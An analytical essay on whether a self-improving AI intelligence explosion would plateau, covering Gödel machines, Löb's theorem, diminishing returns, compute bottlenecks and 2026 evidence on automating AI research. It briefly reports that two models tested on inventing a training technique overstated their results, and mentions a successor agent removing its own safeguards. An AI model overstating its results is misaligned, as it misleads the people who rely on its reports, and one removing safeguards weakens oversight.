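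The comparison with leaving the code alone takes into account that the machine could keep searching for a better rewrite. Suppose one rewrite is available now and would bring 105 units of reward. By searching a little longer, the machine would lose 2 units but find another rewrite that brings 110. Leaving the code alone is then worth 108, so the machine can't prove that the first rewrite is better, assuming its axioms are true, and it keeps searching. Schmidhuber therefore proves that every rewrite the machine makes is *globally optimal*, meaning that it never takes a small improvement that would rule out a larger one later.

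This guarantee covers only what the machine can prove. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Schmidhuber accepts that even with unlimited computing power, a Gödel machine has to ignore improvements whose benefit it can't prove. A real one would also have to ignore those whose proofs take too long to find. This didn't worry him, because if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either".

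People often make useful changes without proof that they will work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Legg's paper suggests that a machine that made only changes it could prove useful could miss many good ones. He showed that every consistent formal system has a complexity threshold. For any level above that threshold, some predictors can learn every sequence up to that level, but the system can't prove that any particular predictor does.

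Schmidhuber thought Gödel machines were well on the way to an intelligence explosion. In 2012 Chalmers urged caution because working versions lagged far behind the theory. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that an idealized self-improvement program for language models is equivalent to a Gödel machine and has the same guarantee. The program also has the same weakness, which is that the guarantee holds only for changes with a proof.

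### Trusting a successor

A machine that relies on proofs has a further problem if its successor will rely on them too. It can't foresee every proof the successor will find, so it has to show in general that whatever the successor proves is true. Suppose both use the same formal system, T. The machine then has to prove, within T, statements of the form

if T proves X, then X is true.

Suppose a machine reasons in T, a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic. Consider the statement "if T proves X, then X is true". When X is "0 = 1", which is false, the statement means that T never proves X, which is the same as T being consistent. Gödel showed that T can't prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem, from 1955, extends this to every X by showing that T can prove the statement only if it can prove X. So the machine can approve each proof it has seen, but it can't approve in advance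 all the proofs that a successor like itself might find.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). The machine could build a successor that uses a weaker formal system, which the machine can prove sound. But the successor could then prove only a still weaker system sound, so each generation would be able to prove less than the last.

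Yampolskiy's list of limits includes Löb's theorem and a related difficulty, the *procrastination paradox*. If a machine determines that making an improvement tomorrow would be just as good as making it today, it has no reason to act now. The next day it is in the same position, so it may put the improvement off forever.

Löb's theorem is a serious obstacle for a machine that requires certainty. A machine that accepts strong evidence could build its successor anyway, as people do when they train a new AI model or hire a manager, so the theorem is a weak argument for a plateau. It matters more for safety, because a machine that goes ahead without a proof can't be certain that its successor will keep its goals. Demski pursues the problem for this reason in *Understanding Trust*, looking for properties that an agent would preserve in every successor it builds, so that it has no motive to remove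 its own safeguards.

Rice's theorem implies that no general method can decide for every possible program whether it has a given nontrivial behaviour, such as being a better designer than its creator. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a system that proposes changes to itself and finds a gap between how good a change looks and how good it is. Better tests alone can't close this gap, which closes only if the system chooses from a finite list of proposals and tests each one for a limited time.

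Developers usually work within such limits. If a machine tries 100 rewrites on 1,000 tasks each, with a limit of one minute per task, the tests take at most about 69 days on one computer or 100 minutes on a thousand. The winner is the best of those 100 rewrites at those tasks, but a better rewrite may exist, and the winner may do badly at tasks that take more than a minute.

Some recent coding agents improve themselves by editing their own code. This produces a family tree of versions, and developers usually let the versions with the highest benchmark scores produce the next ones. Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that a version's score is an unreliable guide to how much its descendants will improve. They therefore judge a version by its *clade*, the branch of the tree that grows from it. This replaces the proof that Schmidhuber required with an estimate,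 which is less certain but possible to obtain.

### Getting stuck on a hill

Even a machine that can recognize a better design may not be able to reach one. Engineers often picture designs as points on a landscape, where height represents quality. A designer who makes only small changes and keeps those that help is climbing a hill. At the top, called a *local maximum*, every small change makes the design worse, although there may be much higher hills nearby. In the 1940s, for example, propeller aeroplanes were approaching the highest speed that propellers allow, and no series of small changes to a propeller would have produced a jet engine.

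Chalmers gives two reasons to think machines would not stay stuck for long. The first is that a mind can vary in enormously many ways. If a design can vary in two independent ways, each with an even chance of leading to an improvement, one design in four has no improvement available. With a hundred independent ways, only about one in 10³⁰ has none. But the parts of a mind are not independent, and a design that somebody has already improved for years is not typical. Finding one helpful change among millions of useless ones can also take a long time.

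The second reason is what Chalmers calls "hill-leaping". A designer who sees a promising area some distance away can go straight there, as engineers did when they worked out the theory of the jet engine before building one. Evolution can't, because every intermediate animal has to survive and reproduce. This is a good reason to expect designers to get past obstacles that stopped evolution, but it doesn't guarantee that they can reach every area, since somebody has to see it first. Chalmers allows that some areas may be impossible to reach by either method, but thinks the two together can take machines far beyond ordinary human abilities.

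A related worry is that humans are not at a *takeoff point*, meaning higher levels of intelligence exist but we can't create anything above our own. The neural systems engineer Igor Aleksander argued that we would need complete knowledge of ourselves to design a system more intelligent than humans. Chalmers replied that we could copy a brain without understanding it and learn how it works by experimenting on the copy. Artificial evolution and machine learning might not require any knowledge of the brain.

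Yampolskiy thinks that machines at any level of intelligence could be unable to understand themselves, just as a squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works. A system's complexity might grow faster than its ability to understand itself. He calls this the "Munchausen obstacle", after the baron who claimed to have lifted himself out of a swamp by his own hair. He adds, too, that a system modeling itself completely would need all its memory for the model, with none left to record the result.

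A system doesn't have to model everything it is doing to improve its own design, though. Programmers regularly use a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run, to translate a new version of the same compiler, and the source code takes up a tiny part of the computer's memory. A large team can also build something that no member fully understands, and a machine could divide the work among many copies of itself.

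Mistakes may be a more practical obstacle. Yampolskiy points out that errors that are harmless at first are hard to find and can accumulate over generations, like mutations. Suppose each redesign makes the machine 10% more intelligent but has a 1% chance of introducing a fatal flaw that nobody notices. A hundredfold rise would take 49 generations, with a 61% chance of avoiding such a flaw. A trillionfold rise would take 290 generations, with only a 5% chance. A machine that kept copies of its earlier versions could go back and try again, so these errors would be more likely to slow the process than to end it, provided at least one version could tell that something had gone wrong.

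It becomes harder to tell whether a change has made a machine more intelligent as machines improve, because nobody knows how to test for intelligence far above the tester's own. Yampolskiy adds that most changes bring both gains and losses. It isn't obvious whether a system that gets better at chess and worse at poker has improved. People can still test some individual skills beyond human level. They can rank chess programs that would beat any human by having them play each other, and a simple program can check a mathematical proof that no human could have found. Skills such as political judgement have no similar test, so machines might plateau in them while continuing to improve at chess and mathematics.

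Despite listing many obstacles, Yampolskiy suggests that self-improving systems may all end up with much the same design. If intelligence has an upper limit, he expects different systems to reach it by different routes and then shorten their code until they arrive at something like a computable version of AIXI. This assumes that none of the obstacles stops them. If some do, two systems that start from different designs could get stuck at different local optima.

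### Whether a mind needs a world

Several of Chalmers's critics thought designers would leave out something essential to intelligence. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield stressed understanding, the psychiatrist Chris Nunn stressed culture, and the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen stressed embodiment, meaning that a human mind has a body and acts in the world. Heylighen also argued that an AI might lack values, because values require a rich environment, and that this would slow an intelligence explosion until it levelled off.

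Chalmers answered that his argument doesn't depend on intelligence being only information processing. If intelligence requires a body and a culture, designers can put the AI in a robot and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate the surroundings along with the brain. A rich environment would also give the AI a source of values.

This is a good answer to the claim that machines can't have what we have, but Chalmers concedes that simulating an environment may take more resources than simulating a brain alone. The simulation also has to be accurate in the ways that matter, and its designers may not know what those are. A robot in the real world avoids this problem but can learn only as fast as real events happen. Yampolskiy notes that even a human baby, which has suitable hardware from the start, needs decades of education to perform like an adult.

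If every new generation of machines needed twenty years of experience, the 49 generations needed for a hundredfold rise would take almost a thousand years. Machines could shorten this by passing on what they had learned, or by having a thousand robots learn at once and share the results, except where a lesson depends on waiting.

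## Diminishing returns and where they would stop the process

Machines that have to wait for real events would still improve, but slowly. Diminishing returns might also only slow the process, or they might end it, depending on how fast the gains shrink.

### Gains that run out and gains that only get smaller

With gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, each half the last, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level, however many generations follow. Now suppose the gains are 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, so that the *n*th gain is 10% divided by *n*. These gains also shrink towards zero, but intelligence has no limit. The table gives the total rise in each case:

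| Generations | Each gain is half the last | The *n*th gain is 10%/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| 10 | 21% | 33% |
| 100 | 21% | 67% |
| 620 | 21% | 100% |
| 6 × 10¹⁹ | 21% | 9,900% |

Only the halving gains lead to a strict plateau. But even at one generation per second, the 10%/*n* gains would take almost two trillion years to raise intelligence a hundredfold, so in practice those machines would get stuck too. Results from the first two generations would not be enough to tell which column applied.

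McDermott objected that exponentially shrinking improvements reach a limit, as the halving gains do. The 10%/*n* gains also shrink, but their cumulative improvement has no limit, so diminishing returns alone don't establish that there is one. Chalmers answered McDermott with a fixed minimum gain, which excludes both columns of the table because the gains in each eventually fall below any fixed amount.

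Ord treats self-improvement as a series of steps, each with a gain and a duration. He proves that capability goes to infinity on a definite date only if the gains add up without limit and the durations add up to a finite time. If the first generation of machines gained 10% and each later gain was half the one before, capability would end up 21% above where it started, even if the machines got through a million generations in an afternoon. Machines that gained 10% every time but needed at least a week per generation would eventually pass every finite level, but would never reach infinity. In this model, the durations affect the pace of improvement but not its endpoint, which depends only on the gains.

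### The returns parameter

Recent models of self-improving AI often describe diminishing returns with a single number, *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is all the research done on the problem so far, and efficiency doubles when software can do the same work with half the computing. If *r* is 0.5, researchers have to quadruple their cumulative effort to double efficiency once.

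Two effects lower *r*. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so later ones take more work. Researchers working at the same time also duplicate some of each other's work, so twice as many people get less than twice as much done.

Once AI does the research, more efficient software allows the same chips to run more AI researchers. Suppose research labour grows in step with software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then doubles the workforce, but the next doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. It therefore takes

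2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. For *r* = 1.2 this is about 0.89, so every doubling is faster than the one before. For *r* = 0.7 it is about 1.35, so every doubling is slower. If the first doubling takes one year, the totals are:

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to 1,000 times | Time to a million times | Time to a trillion times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years | 8.3 years | 9.1 years |
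| 1 | 1 | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53 years | 1,100 years | 420,000 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1,000 years | 1 million years | 1.1 trillion years |

With *r* at 1.2, infinitely many doublings fit into a little over nine years, which is a singularity in the strict sense. With *r* below 1, growth keeps slowing but never stops, and efficiency eventually passes any given level.

These figures assume that *r* stays constant forever, which can't be true if efficiency has a ceiling. Close to the ceiling, even a very large amount of research can't double efficiency again, so *r* has to fall towards zero.

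If *r* starts to fall early, progress can nearly stop while software is still far below its ceiling. Forethought roughly estimates that software could improve about a trillionfold, or 40 doublings. If *r* fell steadily from 1.2 to zero over those doublings and the first took a month, the next few would be slightly faster, and software would be a million times as efficient after about four and a half years. But the 26th doubling would take about 80 years and the 31st about 75,000. A century after the process began, software would still be less than a ten-thousandth as efficient as it could be.

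Ord illustrates growth towards a limit with another model, in which the slowdown comes much later. The growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling the system has reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, the system still grows at 90% of its original rate, and it needs only about ten more of its original doubling times to reach 99%. Both models have a ceiling and begin with rapid growth, but the machines come near the ceiling within a reasonable time only in Ord's. Nobody has data from close enough to a ceiling to know which model is more realistic.

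Ord also points out that models like these describe an explosion in efficiency, or in the amount of AI labour, rather than in intelligence. He regards them as a rough lower bound, because an AI could also use its research to make itself more intelligent whenever that helped more. Nobody has yet produced a good model of intelligence itself.

### Returns on thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the key issue was the return on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much better a mind gets when it uses its thinking to get faster hardware, more hardware or better algorithms. He wanted both sides to write down the return curves they had in mind, so that historical evidence could rule some out.

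Yudkowsky's most important evidence came from human evolution. Human brains are roughly three times as large as those of chimpanzees, but the difference in ability is much greater. Natural selection also kept producing more intelligent hominids without any sign that each gain required exponentially more selection pressure than the last. Yudkowsky inferred that returns did not diminish steeply between apes and humans. He acknowledged, however, that our history may be unrepresentative, because even if returns had diminished steeply in most lineages, only the few that got past the difficulty would be able to discuss it.

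Even if the inference is right, it covers only the range from apes to humans. Returns might stay high up to the human level and collapse shortly above it. The evidence helps somewhat in estimating the pace of the first steps beyond human intelligence, but very little in estimating where the process would stop.

Yudkowsky also discussed Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and the long improvement of chess programs. He found that people drew opposite conclusions from each, because some focused on the decades of steady progress and others on the increasing amounts of computing and research needed to sustain it.

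Nick Bostrom proposed a simple formula in *Superintelligence* (2014), which Thorstad discusses in detail:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance.

*Optimization power* is the amount of design effort, adjusted for its quality. *Recalcitrance* is how much effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. If a machine does all of its own design work, and its effort is proportional to its intelligence *I*, then the result depends on how recalcitrance changes:

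| Recalcitrance | Growth of intelligence |
|---|---|
| Falls as 1/*I* | Reaches infinity on a definite date |
| Stays constant | Exponential |
| Rises in proportion to *I* | The same amount every year |
| Rises as *I*² | Slows down, but passes every level |
| Becomes infinite at some level | Never passes that level |

Only the last row has an upper limit. In the others, each improvement may be much harder than the one before, but none is impossible.

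Bostrom's example of a very fast explosion uses the first row and adds a constant amount of effort from people. It supposes that people alone would double the machine's capability every 18 months. Starting from the point when the machine contributes as much to its own improvement as everybody else combined, its capability doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

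Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance might be low. Engineers could quickly simplify the first brain emulation, a machine could read the whole Library of Congress, and more hardware could make it faster. We might also be only one software idea away from superintelligence. Thorstad accepts that some of these improvements are plausible but thinks they would soon run out. He notes that humanity already has the Library of Congress and has benefited from it only to a limited extent. A single idea could in principle produce a sudden leap, but Bostrom offered no evidence that we are that close.

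### Thorstad's five objections

Thorstad is willing to grant that machines might approach human intelligence, but he gives five reasons to doubt that their growth would then keep accelerating until they were far above us.

An intelligence explosion would require very fast growth to continue over several orders of magnitude, and Thorstad thinks such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence. He cites a 1960 model of world population that fitted the accelerating growth of its time and implied an infinite population by 2026. The population in 2026 is about eight billion, and growth has been slowing for decades.

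This is a good warning against extending a curve, but it isn't evidence that intelligence in particular will level off. Faster-than-exponential growth has lasted a long time before. Ord cites 1993 work by the economist Michael Kremer, which found that over the last million years the human population's growth rate rose as the population got larger. That acceleration eventually ended, but only after the population had reached a size that would have seemed absurd to anyone living near the start of that period.

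Good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the slow fish near the surface are caught first. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014, but their research became eighteen times less productive. Thorstad adds that replacing the researchers with AI would not help, because the problems themselves get harder.

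Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but *r* already takes this into account. An explosion requires the supply of labour to grow faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas, and the chip example is more favourable to an explosion than Thorstad suggests. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled between 21 and 22 times in those 43 years, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. That is about five transistor doublings for each doubling of research effort, so *r* is about 5, far above the threshold of 1. If the research workforce had grown in proportion to transistor counts, it would have grown about three millionfold instead of eighteenfold.

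By that calculation, a steep fall in research productivity is compatible with accelerating growth. It doesn't prove that an explosion in chip technology was possible, because chipmakers also needed factories costing billions of dollars, which research labour can't replace. Thorstad thinks diminishing productivity may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what we know, but he worries that a small decline adds up over many rounds. That would slow the rounds down, but it would not by itself create a maximum level of intelligence.

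**Bottlenecks.** The slowest necessary part of a process limits its speed. If programmers could eliminate nine-tenths of a computation's running time but could not speed up the rest, the whole would run only ten times as fast. For self-improving AI, the slow part might be mining materials or building power plants and factories. This is a strong reason to expect slower progress, but machines that work only ten times as fast as people can still reach any level that people would eventually have reached, and perhaps go further.

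Physical limits affect where an intelligence explosion would end. Chips overheat if engineers push too much power through them, and the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across. But today's chips are still very far from the limits that physics sets, and software can improve without any change in the chips. Thorstad's more modest point that growth will slow while engineers look for ways around each obstacle seems right.

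Intelligence grows more slowly than its inputs. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million times, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. Thorstad cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. In all five fields, computing use grew exponentially over time while performance rose only linearly.

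Whether chess programs show diminishing returns depends on the scale used to measure them. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so Ord thinks one could equally well report that the programs improve exponentially. The choice of scale less easily explains the diminishing returns in weather forecasting, because each extra day of useful forecast is worth about the same to a farmer.

A post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy considers what would happen if designing machines had diminishing returns like those in chess, with the rate of improvement proportional to the logarithm of intelligence. Over a long time *T*, intelligence would then grow roughly as *T* log *T*, which is barely faster than linear growth. As the post argues, this is a serious problem for Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, though intelligence growing at this rate would still have no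 upper limit.

Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom depends heavily on this last objection. Bostrom argued for falling recalcitrance by supposing that capability had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that effort rose eighteenfold, so recalcitrance must have risen. But Bostrom defined recalcitrance as the effort needed for one *unit* of improvement. If transistors are the units, each one became far easier to add, because by the end of the period chipmakers were adding about three million times as many per year with eighteen times the effort. Recalcitrance rises only if we measure intelligence on something like a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts as one unit. Thorstad has good reasons to prefer such a scale to a transistor count, but they come from his fifth objection, not from the eighteenfold rise in effort.

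### Replies to the sceptics

In 2011, Loosemore and Goertzel argued that an intelligence explosion was probable. They considered whether it could be limited by slow economic growth, a lack of investment, the need for experiments, the complexity of software, expensive hardware, limited bandwidth or the speed of light. They expected funding to be easy to find once somebody demonstrated a machine with human-level intelligence. They took the need for experiments more seriously, because a chemical reaction or a clinical trial doesn't speed up when the scientist thinks faster. But they thought a very fast mind could run many experiments at once, design smaller and quicker ones, and learn more from each result.

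They allowed that the first such machine might need an enormous and expensive computer, in which case nobody could make thousands of copies at once and progress would be slower at first. Nearly every item on their list affects the pace of progress, but software complexity is the most likely to affect where it ends, since a mind might become too complicated for any designer, including itself, to improve.

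Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson replied to the recent philosophical criticism in a 2025 paper, which they presented to the AI-safety community in *rebooting the singularity*. They distinguish a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety, is supported by much better arguments and is less vulnerable to the objections. They also defend the strong version with evidence on progress in machine learning and a new mathematical model.

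Separating the two versions is a good way to answer Thorstad, because his objections get weaker as the claimed rise gets smaller. A tenfold improvement in a year would require far fewer new ideas than a trillionfold one, and might be over before most bottlenecks mattered. For the same reason, a successful defence of the weak version does not support the idea that machines would approach a ceiling.

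Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum post of *rebooting the singularity* disagree about how much copies of an AI researcher would add. A company that hires more engineers eventually has to settle for worse ones. Copying its best engineer, called Ava in the discussion, would avoid this problem, so one commenter expects twice as many Avas to do about twice the work. Another accepts this for the first few copies but expects diminishing returns after that. Even excellent engineers can get in each other's way on a large project, and exact copies might all have the same idea.

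### Estimates of *r*

To estimate *r*, researchers compare how much effort has gone into a field with how much its software has improved. If cumulative effort doubled five times while efficiency doubled six times, *r* is 1.2. In 2024, Epoch AI's researchers estimated an *r* of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision, putting them on different sides of the threshold.

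For AI as a whole, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a central estimate of 1.2 for *r* in 2025, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If the first doubling takes a year, 40 doublings would take about two and a half years with *r* constant at 3.6, but far longer than the present age of the universe with *r* constant at 0.4.

The estimates also share a weakness. In the years they cover, AI companies hired more researchers and bought more chips at the same time. If the chips caused much of the progress, doubling the researchers alone would achieve less than the estimates imply. This could matter a great deal in a rapid software explosion, when the number of AI systems doing research might grow enormously while the number of chips hardly changed.

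### Whether chips would hold back the researchers

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing power. They fitted two statistical models to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In the baseline model, labour and computing power were substitutes, so a company short of chips could make up for it with more research labour. The second model took into account that experiments have to grow as the best AI models do. In that model, labour and computing power were complements, so each was of limited use without the other.

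How much extra research labour speeds up progress depends heavily on how well it can substitute for chips. Suppose labour and chips matter equally today, and a company increases its research labour ten thousandfold without buying more chips. If the two are good substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 2, research goes about 2,550 times as fast. If they are complements, with an elasticity of 0.5, research goes just under twice as fast, and adding another million researchers makes almost no difference.

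More efficient software can partly make up for limited hardware by letting a company run more experiments on the same chips. This helps only if researchers can learn what they need from experiments smaller than the best existing AI systems. The two models give different results because they make different assumptions about this.

If the pessimistic model is right, research could never go much faster than it does now, so there might be no software explosion. But progress would continue, and with research at a constant speed and *r* at 1.2, efficiency would grow slightly faster than linearly for as long as *r* stayed there. A shortage of chips therefore limits the pace of progress, and companies can relieve it by building more chips.

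Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts better software as extra hardware, is already growing about tenfold a year. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Multiplying these factors gives about eleven, which the researchers round down to ten. Spending can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year for long, because it would soon exceed the whole economy. If it stayed constant, effective compute would still grow about 4.5-fold a year.

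They also expect developers to run out of high-quality training text later this decade. Training on text generated by models can make today's models worse, though the researchers think more capable systems may be able to generate good data through simulations and interaction with the world. A lack of data could slow progress, and machines with no way of getting information about a skill might plateau in it regardless of how much computing power they had.

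It is uncertain whether more effective compute also means more intelligence. Genewein and colleagues say that capabilities might grow in proportion to effective compute, or each further gain might require exponentially more of it. They note that growth in finite systems usually follows an S-shaped curve, and that nobody knows when the slowdown would begin for AI that does AI research. They think self-improvement might lead to an intelligence explosion, stall quite quickly or do anything in between.

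Machines could keep getting cheaper to run even if their intelligence stopped increasing. If the cost of running a given model fell by a factor of four each year, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years. The same budget could then run thousands of times as many machines, though none would be more intelligent than before.

### How much of the research AI can do

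All of these calculations assume that AI can replace human researchers. Evidence from 2026 suggests that it can do a growing share of the work but not yet all of it.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) presents early results from InnovationEval, a test of whether a model can discover a new training technique as good as one from a recent human paper it has never seen. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The models could design and run their own experiments, and they used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, though neither fully matched the technique. They already knew about it, so their results are weaker evidence of their ability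 to invent.

This was a test of one technique, and another might have done better or worse, but other evidence from the same year points in the same direction. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents spent six days on the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the papers' authors graded the results and rejected both.

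*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that in October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

The work left to people would limit the speed of research, as Thorstad's point about bottlenecks implies. If agents did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go about 1.9 times as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Automating the last few per cent would therefore speed up research more than automating the first half. The last few per cent may also be the hardest to automate, if they consist of the kind of invention that InnovationEval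 tests.

These results concern how soon a rapid rise could begin and how fast it could be, not where it would end. A model that can't yet invent a training technique might have a successor that can, and progress might plateau a year after a model starts doing all of its developers' research.

### What measurements can predict

Ord expects self-improvement to go through several phases. At first, human researchers set the pace. As AI takes over more of the work, each generation takes less time than the last, so growth accelerates. But some steps will always take a minimum amount of time, and once the machines reach that minimum, growth becomes steady again at a much higher rate. For example, 10% gains every six months compound to 21% a year, while 10% gains every week would multiply capability by about 140 in a year. Finally, growth slows as the machines approach an upper limit, which may be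 a plateau or a ceiling.

Someone who measured the process during the accelerating phase might wrongly conclude that it was heading for infinity, or during the steady phase that it would go on forever. Ord therefore argues that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. He still counts a high *r* as evidence for an explosion and recommends tracking how *r* changes and how long each generation takes.

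Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. When *r* is close to 1, a small error in estimating it greatly changes the forecast. If the first doubling takes a year, 40 doublings take about 23 years with *r* at 1.05 and about 89 years with *r* at 0.95.

The endpoint is even harder to detect from growth rates. In Ord's model of growth towards a limit, a system at 1% of its ceiling grows only 1% more slowly than it would with no ceiling. No existing estimate of *r* is precise enough to reveal a difference that small, since the highest value in Forethought's range is nine times the lowest.

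## How far human intelligence is from the ceiling

Growth rates can't show how far away the ceiling is, so the claim that it lies far above humans needs other evidence. Supporters of the claim point to how human intelligence evolved and to the physical weaknesses of brains. In a few areas, mainly games and mathematics, people can also measure some of the room above human performance.

### Evolution and upper bounds

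Chalmers argues that it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper bound on intelligence. Natural selection favored greater intelligence only as far as it led to more surviving children, given that a large brain needs more food and a large head makes birth harder. The upper bound depends instead on physics and logic, so it would be a coincidence if human intelligence were close to it.

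In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom suggested that we are probably close to the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation, because our ancestors started one soon, in evolutionary terms, after they became able to. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and people began farming roughly 12,000 years ago. This puts us near a minimum, but we can't work out from it how far we are from the ceiling.

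Evolution sometimes reaches upper bounds. Rod cells in the human eye can respond to a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light, and some enzymes work about as fast as molecules can drift into them. But eyes and enzymes have had hundreds of millions of years to improve, while brains as large as ours are very new, which counts in Chalmers's favour.

His argument is weaker if the ceiling is easy to reach. Most adults play noughts and crosses perfectly, for example, and nobody considers that a coincidence. If intelligence in general had a similarly low ceiling, even a young species could be near it. The argument therefore works best for someone who already has some reason to think the ceiling isn't low.

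Hutter points out that dogs are more intelligent than worms and humans are more intelligent than dogs, and that neither difference is only one of speed. He finds it plausible that the series continues beyond humans, and sees no good argument that humans are near the top even of what biology allows. This makes at least one level above human intelligence likely, but it doesn't show how many there are.

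### What holds brains back

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest, while a machine can draw as much power as its owners will pay for. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip goes through billions of cycles. The brain's fastest signals travel about three million times more slowly than light. Chalmers expects these limits, along with the brain's architecture, to restrict any improvement that keeps a biological core.

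Machines have further advantages that increase with computing power, according to Genewein and colleagues. A language model can take in several books in seconds and keep far more in its working memory than a person can. An AI can also move to a better computer, perhaps while it is running, and go back to a saved copy if something goes wrong.

Machines' biggest advantage over humans may be that they can be copied. If it takes twelve years to train a surgeon, training a thousand takes 12,000 person-years, and most of what they have learned disappears when they retire. A machine would need to learn the same skills only once, and its owners could then make a thousand copies in an afternoon. The copies could share what each of them learned from new patients.

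Machines have disadvantages too. Analogue computation could in principle use less energy than digital computation, and a digital machine has to convert signals whenever it deals with the physical world. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that slow communication may even help us, because people can exchange so little information that they have to form simple, deep models of the world and of each other. A machine that can take in everything may never need to. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human data seem to pick up at least some of our abstractions, though nobody knows whether that is enough.

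A device with the brain's limits is very unlikely to be the best that physics allows. But most of a machine's advantages over the brain let it do more work in less time, and a thousand copies of a surgeon may still be unable to perform an operation that is beyond the original. Superhuman speed is much easier to establish than superhuman understanding, and one prominent critic thinks that only superhuman speed is possible.

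### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the field of quantum computing, believes that people are *universal explainers*, able to understand anything that can be understood. Machines could therefore differ from us only in speed and memory. He set out his reasoning to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*:

1. A brain is a universal computer, so apart from limits of speed and memory it can run any program that any other computer can run.
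2. People can overcome those limits. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
3. A mind can't need special hardware for mathematical insight, or for love, that is anything more than a computer. An artificial part that sent the same signals to the rest of the brain would do the same job.

In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch argued that no program can be more than an AGI, because none can exceed the abilities of a universal Turing machine.

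The astronomer Martin Rees disagrees, and thinks extraterrestrials may understand things that are as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* sides with Rees, arguing that natural selection designed us to reproduce, not to understand black holes. Deutsch can answer that evolution's purpose doesn't restrict what a universal computer can do. He even guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if somebody changed its connections neuron by neuron.

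Patel objected that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people can't find the expiry date on a driving licence. It is hard to believe that they could all have invented quantum computing. Deutsch replied that, except in cases of brain damage, they lack only software. His example was a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Patel then pointed out that identical twins raised in different families still have very similar IQ scores, which suggests that people differ in hardware. Deutsch thought that adults might be responding to some unidentified trait the twins share. Patel's explanation seems simpler, although neither has evidence about what a person could understand with unlimited time.

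Even if Deutsch is right about universality, that implies very little about performance. If a machine does 10¹⁵ calculations in one second, a person repeating them with a pencil at one every ten seconds would need about 320 million years to get the same answer. The person could also follow the steps without understanding them, just as a clerk could carry out a chess program's instructions without learning what a bishop is. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, a discussion of his view, adds that only a computer with infinite memory is truly universal. A finite memory limits which theories a mind can hold, so more memory can let a mind hold theories that another can't hold at all.

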